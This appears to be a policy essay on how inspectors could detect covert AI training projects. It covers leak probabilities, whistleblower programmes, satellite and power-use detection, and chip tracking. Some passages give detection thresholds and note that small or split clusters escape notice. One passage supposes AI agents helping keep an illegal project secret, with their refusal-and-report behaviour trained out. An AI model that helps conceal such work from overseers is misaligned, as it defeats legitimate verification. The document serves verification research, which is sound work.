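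Researchers who suddenly stop publishing can also hint at a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. The field's best-known researchers were no longer publishing at all. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right, but the missing papers didn't show where the project was or how far it had got, and the Soviets learned that from spies.

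The International Atomic Energy Agency still collects scientific papers as part of its inspections, and Scher thinks the practice would adapt easily to AI. However, Flyorov's method worked because a whole field that normally published its work stopped all at once, whereas the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also make publishing prohibited research illegal, so honest researchers would stop publishing it too. Inspectors would learn more from a researcher who had also disappeared from permitted work.

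Money and addresses may be better clues. A researcher who accepts a large payment for taking on legal risk has income that doesn't come from a known employer, and tax officials or banks may notice. If the team works in one building, several former colleagues may move to the same city within months. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research, which would make such patterns easier to spot. But each clue can have innocent explanations, and members of a remote team wouldn't need to move.

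Recruiting is itself a risk for the sponsor, because the people who turn an offer down also know about it. If one person in four accepts, a sponsor who needs 50 has to approach 200. Suppose each of the 150 who refuse has a 1% chance of reporting the offer:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

This assumes they understood what the job was. Someone who refuses has broken no law and loses nothing by reporting, so the true chance could easily be higher than 1%.

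### Getting people to talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to find violations through people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. All three rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. They need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could have whistleblower programmes and interviews ready within a year.

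The best model for rewards is a programme run by the SEC, the US financial regulator. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $100 million penalty against a company would earn the whistleblower $10 million to $30 million, several years' pay even for a researcher paid $3 million a year to take part. A criminal group may have no assets a court can seize, so governments would have to fund those rewards themselves.

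Protection may matter as much as money, since many insiders will have broken the law too. The draft treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, including criminal charges, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, which matters because the people who build a data center, sell the chips or handle the payments may notice something even if no researcher talks. Rewards could tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a claim independently.

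Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Six interviewers could see almost everyone in a pool of 5,000 in a year if each saw four people a day for 220 days. Lying is a harder problem. The CIA and NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection would make interviews more useful but don't recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

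Intelligence agencies can investigate without a team's cooperation by looking for unusual payments, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, and arms treaties since the 1970s have explicitly accepted such monitoring. But AI research has a smaller physical footprint than a weapons programme. Scher and colleagues expect a determined agency to notice a large project, but they concede that work on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

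In a sting operation, investigators pose as a sponsor looking for researchers or as a customer who wants to rent chips illegally. Police use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people who buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. A sting catches people who are willing to take part rather than finding existing projects, and it may tempt some who would never have acted on their own. Its main value may be deterrence. Researchers who know that an offer could come from the police have a reason to refuse and report it, which makes recruiting harder for real sponsors.

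Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Inspectors would then have to confirm the reports. The draft treaty lets them visit a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if its governing council agrees unanimously, and no more than 20 times a year in any one country. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a similar right to request short-notice inspections, but none has ever used it. For a private group, a domestic search warrant would usually be quicker.

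### The arithmetic of a leak

A simple model shows how the risk depends on the size of the team. Suppose each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *p* of exposing the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the results are:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% for 300 people

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% for 30 people

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% for five people

OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues, and a secret project of that size would be very unlikely to stay secret for a year. The risk of exposure also grows with time. Over two years, it would be 63% for a team of 50 and about 10% for a team of five.

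The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often people expose secret AI projects. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a similar rate from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the US internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used that to calculate the yearly chance that any one person would expose it.

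| Case | People (Grimes's estimate) | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Put into the model, these rates give very different answers from 1%.

| Insiders | Risk in one year at 1% each | At Grimes's highest rate | At Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
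| 300 | 95% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Grimes's paper suggests that a covert AI team of a few dozen would probably keep its secret. Even with 2,531 people, its lowest leak rate gives only a 5% chance of exposure in five years. People often cite the paper as proof that someone always talks, but its estimate of exposure within about four years is for a secret shared by hundreds of thousands.

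### Why Grimes's rates are unreliable

Critics have found several problems with these rates, and not all of them bias the rates in the same direction. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate could be lower. The three cases are also very different. For example, health officials published the Tuskegee study's results in medical journals for years, so it was hardly secret in the usual sense.

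Grimes's headcounts create an error in the other direction, making the chance of a leak per person too low. He counted all NSA staff as insiders, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. Grimes's method gives a yearly chance of a leak of 0.04% per person with 300 insiders and 0.4% with 30, which is not far from the illustrative 1%.

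Fortunately, one result doesn't depend on the headcount. An even chance of exposure over six years means a yearly risk for the whole programme of:

1 − 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 11%

A covert AI project with as many insiders as PRISM, each just as likely to talk, would therefore have about an 11% chance of a leak each year, however many insiders PRISM had. This is still a guess from a single case, but it is more useful than a rate that depends on counting every NSA employee.

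Robbins also found a mathematical error in Grimes's model. For a group that shrinks as its members die, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell, which is impossible. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a formula that adds up the risk correctly as a group changes size. The error makes little difference for a project that lasts only a few years.

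Hagen's last objection matters more for AI. A secret only has to last until the people behind it have what they want. If someone exposes a covert team a month after it finishes its model, the police can arrest the staff, but copies of the model may already be elsewhere.

### Loyalty, fear and partial knowledge

The model treats insiders as independent, but real colleagues are not, since they may share a cause or all be angry with the same boss. Suppose half of all teams are completely loyal, and in the other half each member has a 2% yearly chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the risk that someone talks falls from 95% to about 50% for a team of 300 and hardly changes for a team of five. Shared loyalty therefore protects large projects much more than small ones, though few sponsors could find 300 people who were all loyal.

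Whether someone talks also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if leaving it does members little harm and brings them large rewards. Governments can offer rewards for talking, and can reduce the harm of doing so through asylum and immunity. Harsh penalties discourage people from joining, but without immunity they also give members a reason to stay silent. A criminal group can also use threats to keep its members from talking.

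If someone on a very small team of, say, five people talks, the others can easily guess who it was, so a promise of anonymity offers less protection. But each member probably knows enough to give investigators a detailed and convincing account.

In a larger organization, many employees may know only their own part. An engineer who cleans data or repairs servers may not know that the model is illegal. Such people shouldn't count as insiders in the calculation, so a project with 100 employees may have only 20 who could expose it deliberately. The others may still know useful facts. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what their company has declared and asking whether it matches their work. This works only if inspectors already know about the company.

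A report also has to reach someone who believes it and acts on it. Before Frederic Whitehurst exposed the FBI's forensic failures, he spent years writing hundreds of letters to superiors, who ignored them. Reports about AI may be even easier to dismiss because people are used to exaggerated claims about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether an AI company could hide very rapid progress, argues that the public might dismiss a lone employee's warning as hype. A commenter replied that internal papers or logs would make the warning credible. If investigators followed up half of all true reports, a 1% chance of someone talking would become a 0.5% chance of exposure.

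### People nobody is watching

A sponsor may not need anyone from the known pool. DeepSeek and Arcee both managed without a core of people from the biggest American labs. Engineers like Arcee's could leave their jobs without anyone at FutureSearch noticing. The project would probably take longer, because less experienced people make more mistakes, and that would give each member more chances to talk about it.

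A lawful AI business could also serve as a cover. It has ordinary reasons to advertise for machine-learning engineers and pay them well, so its hiring would not look odd. But it would also employ people who never agreed to break the law. Hagen notes that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases all worked inside the institutions but had not taken part in the wrongdoing. A cover company would have many employees in that position, and they could report the project without confessing to anything.

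AI agents are a more serious problem for inspectors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that agents may keep secrets better than people, because they can't leave and their operators can read everything they write and erase their memories. The essay is about leading AI companies, and it calls such a secret somewhat unlikely but plausible. If one researcher directs the agents for three and a half months, as at Mirendil, a 1% yearly risk of exposure comes to only about 0.3% over that period.

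Baker and colleagues accept that automation would weaken every method that relies on staff, though they expect some people to remain as managers and data-center workers. They also suggest that developers could train agents to refuse illegal work and report it. An agent can't be bribed or threatened like a person, but someone with a copy of the model could train this behavior out of it.

### False alarms and privacy

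Many honest startups look like covert projects. Discovery Loop, founded by four well-known Google researchers, has announced no new hires and has advertised only one job, for what it calls a small, in-person team. Honest researchers can also seem to disappear, either because a non-compete agreement leaves them without a visible employer for up to a year or because they take a different kind of job, as some former DeepSeek contributors did.

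Even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 50 researchers out of 10,000 have joined a covert project. A screening method flags 80% of them, but also 10% of everyone else:

50 × 0.8 = 40 people correctly flagged

9,950 × 0.1 = 995 people wrongly flagged

Only about 4% of the people flagged are in the project. A second, independent clue of the same quality would narrow the list to 32 project members and about 100 innocent people, raising the share to 24%. If no covert project exists, everyone on the list is innocent. Inspectors therefore need several kinds of evidence before they search anyone's home or office.

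Staff movements would be least reliable as a sign of a secret effort just after an agreement took effect, because thousands of researchers from training programmes that had shut down would change jobs, move and stop publishing within a few months. A sponsor who recruited then would be much harder to notice than one who hired away 50 people from labs that were still operating.

Monitoring can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Inspectors who track researchers' jobs, payments and travel collect information that a government could use against critics or political opponents. Scher warns of political repression and harm to legitimate research. Some researchers might avoid permitted work on AI safety or medicine so that they aren't tracked, and others might move to countries outside the agreement.

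Whistleblower programmes are much less intrusive because they don't require watching anyone. Funding permitted research is also less intrusive. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme for AI researchers would let inspectors know where many of them worked without following them.

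## Which traces remain when the team is very small?

If one researcher with AI agents can do the work of a pretraining team, inspectors can't count on an insider to report the project. But a training run takes the same amount of computing whatever the team's size. Inspectors can still look for the money spent on chips, the power the chips draw and the heat they give off.

### What a cluster looks like from outside

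Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a cluster can be before inspectors can no longer detect it. In satellite images, data centers are distinguishable from other buildings mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so the site would stand out. Smaller clusters use the same kinds of cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings.

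| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What else draws similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large groups of towers or chillers | The biggest data centers and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Several hundred data centers or more, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Thousands of data centers, plus large hospitals and hotels |
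| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers and a great many other businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. If the owner is hiding the site, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 might go undetected, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

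The 10,000 figure comes from a single test. A program that classifies satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better. Public researchers usually look for larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on those of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs.

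Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace, and monitoring power use requires the electricity company's help. Power records can reveal a load that stays flat day and night, unlike a shop's or an office's, but the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified have similar loads. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors have to be close to the building, so investigators can use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not to search a whole country.

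*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods a government can use alone from those that need the suspected country's consent. This distinction matters less for a private group, because its own government controls the airspace and can order the electricity company to hand over records. A cooperative government therefore has more ways to find a private cluster than to find a rival state's secret one.

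### A cluster the size of DeepSeek's

Suppose a small team copies DeepSeek-V3's training run on 2,048 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each:

2,048 × 1.3 kW ≈ 2.7 MW

That is about as much as 2,400 American homes use. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, gives a similar figure of 2.9 MW. A 2023 count found about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. Inspectors could visit all of them without finding this cluster, and its power draw is in the range that the satellite program missed.

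If each chip does useful work at 40% of its rated speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster performs about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The two runs would take:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 4 million seconds, or 47 days, for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining

10²⁶ ÷ (8.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 122 million seconds, or 3.9 years, for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30% of their rated speed, the chips would take 62 days to train the older model and 5.2 years to train the frontier one. Few sponsors would wait that long for one model, and better models would have come out long before it was finished. The 25,000 H100s that could train it in about four months draw about 33 MW. So a team that copies an older model can stay below the size at which satellites detect sites well, but a team aiming for the frontier can't yet do so at a single site.

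### A million chips without a known owner

Inspectors can also start from the number of chips made and subtract those they can trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing, so that million is an approximate upper limit on its size.

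This limit is very loose. A million H100s would draw 1.3 gigawatts, which would be extremely hard to hide. At 40% of their rated speed, they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days. More worryingly, a million chips would be enough for 40 clusters of 25,000, or almost 490 clusters the size of DeepSeek's.

Most of the missing chips probably belong to honest owners. According to Epoch AI, the buyers it doesn't list separately include dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and scientific laboratories. Some chips may also have been waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that if installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025.

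According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore account for most of it by dealing with five companies.

Finding the buildings is harder than finding the owners. Epoch AI's public map of data centers covered only 15% of the chips, though it was meant to cover only large sites. Epoch AI warned, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that many data centers under 100 MW may go unreported, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it. The total number of chips has grown since 2025. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

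### What smuggling cases show about purchases

The best evidence on whether authorities notice illegal chip purchases comes from US export controls on China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations covered fewer than 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. It based this rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

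Authorities sometimes catch fairly small purchases. One case on Epoch AI's list involved 1,776 H100s and another about 1,600, both slightly smaller than the cluster in the example. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government is seeking to seize 50 H200s in another case, about three times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites. But these are only the cases that were discovered, so they don't show how often purchases of this size go unnoticed.

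Detection can also come too late. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers made by Supermicro reached China in April and May 2025. In March 2026, they announced the arrest of one of the company's founders, who has pleaded not guilty. Investigators knew about the scheme before then, but a ten-month delay would be long enough to complete six 47-day training runs.

Trade statistics are even less sensitive to small purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H100s would cost about $61 million, or 2% of the gap, which nobody would notice in the totals.

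Records of individual sales are more useful. One broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect a site. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through public records, though it covered only six months of government records and believes it missed many. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware and investigators could compare those reports with customs data.

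A full register of new chips should work better than any of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. This is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips before buildings, since more than 80% of data center power is used for purposes other than AI.

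### When the model itself gives the project away

A team that leaves few traces during training may still reveal itself by using the model. Scher suggests testing the models of declared AI companies for gains in ability that their permitted work can't explain. If a company that is only allowed to run existing models suddenly offers a much better one, inspectors can ask how the company got it.

A secret team has no declared model to test, but inspectors could apply the same reasoning to an unregistered online service or the evidence left by a cyberattack. In 2026 they would learn little from this, because attackers can already download strong open-weight models. During a halt to frontier training, inspectors would know roughly what the best existing models could do, so an attack well beyond those models' abilities would be a stronger clue. It still wouldn't prove that someone had pretrained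 a new model, because post-training can greatly improve an existing one, as it did with Kimi K3.

Discovery also depends on what the sponsor wants the model for. A company that sells access needs customers, any of whom might report it. A criminal group has victims, and investigators can study the attacks. A wealthy individual who uses a model privately, perhaps for trading or research, might never give inspectors anything to examine. The hardware would also be hard to spot, since the 35 or so H100s that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro draw less than 50 kilowatts.

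Even when this method works, it works only after the team has finished the model and perhaps copied it.

### The likeliest trace at three scales

| | A research group | A copy of a known recipe | A bid for the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 H100s | 2,048 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Power | 10 kW | 2.7 MW | 33 MW |
| Chip cost at $30,000 each | $240,000 | $61 million | $750 million |
| Computing | 10²³ FLOP in a year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 47 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months |
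| Likeliest trace | People | Purchases | Hardware |

Barnett found that a research group could test many new methods with eight chips, but reproducing DeepSeek-V3 would take it 33 years. Eight chips are hard to detect, so the group's members are the most likely to reveal it, though a group of two or three may well stay hidden. Some members might publish their results because they believe in the work, and most would keep notes and experiment logs that a search could find. Because the group produces a method, its work might first become visible in a larger project that uses the method.

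If a small team trains a copy on about 2,000 chips, inspectors should look first at purchases. A seller, bank or cloud provider could notice an order that large, whereas the building looks ordinary and there may be very few staff. Later use of the model is a weak clue if similar open-weight models are available. Purchase records help much less if the sponsor bought the chips lawfully before the agreement. Inspectors would then have to compare old sales records with what owners declare, and check the chips that have changed owners.

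Hardware is the trace most likely to reveal a frontier project, because a 33 MW site needs cooling and power equipment that satellites and electricity companies can detect. A $750 million purchase is almost as hard to hide. Splitting the training across smaller sites would leave weaker physical evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of sites with 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 MW each and are probably too small to find by their power use. Inspectors would then depend more on chip records.

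### How long compute stays a reliable check

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually track compute through six largely independent layers of verification, three that monitor the chips and three that rely on people, and that each layer could work alone. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A 47-day run on 2,048 chips is at or just below the lower end of that range, and a group with eight chips is far below it.

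Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about and track new ones from the factory. Only the search for hidden chips stops working. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement, and that stock could only shrink as chips failed.

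The opposing argument is that those older chips become more useful every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability sixfold a year, and new chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, a run that now needs 33 MW would need far less a year later:

33 MW ÷ (6 × 1.6) ≈ 3.4 MW

The power needed would fall below 10 MW in about six months. If chip tracking kept newer chips from the team, that would take eight months, or 13 months if methods improved only threefold a year. Preventing sales of new chips would therefore delay the drop somewhat, but better methods account for most of it.

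After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 700 H100s could do what takes 25,000 today. A site that small would need only the kind of chillers found on many hospitals and hotels, and a million missing chips would be enough for about 1,400 such clusters. Satellites and power records may therefore be a reliable check on today's frontier capabilities for only about a year. Chip records could remain useful for much longer, but only if governments register most existing chips before a few hundred are enough to match those capabilities.
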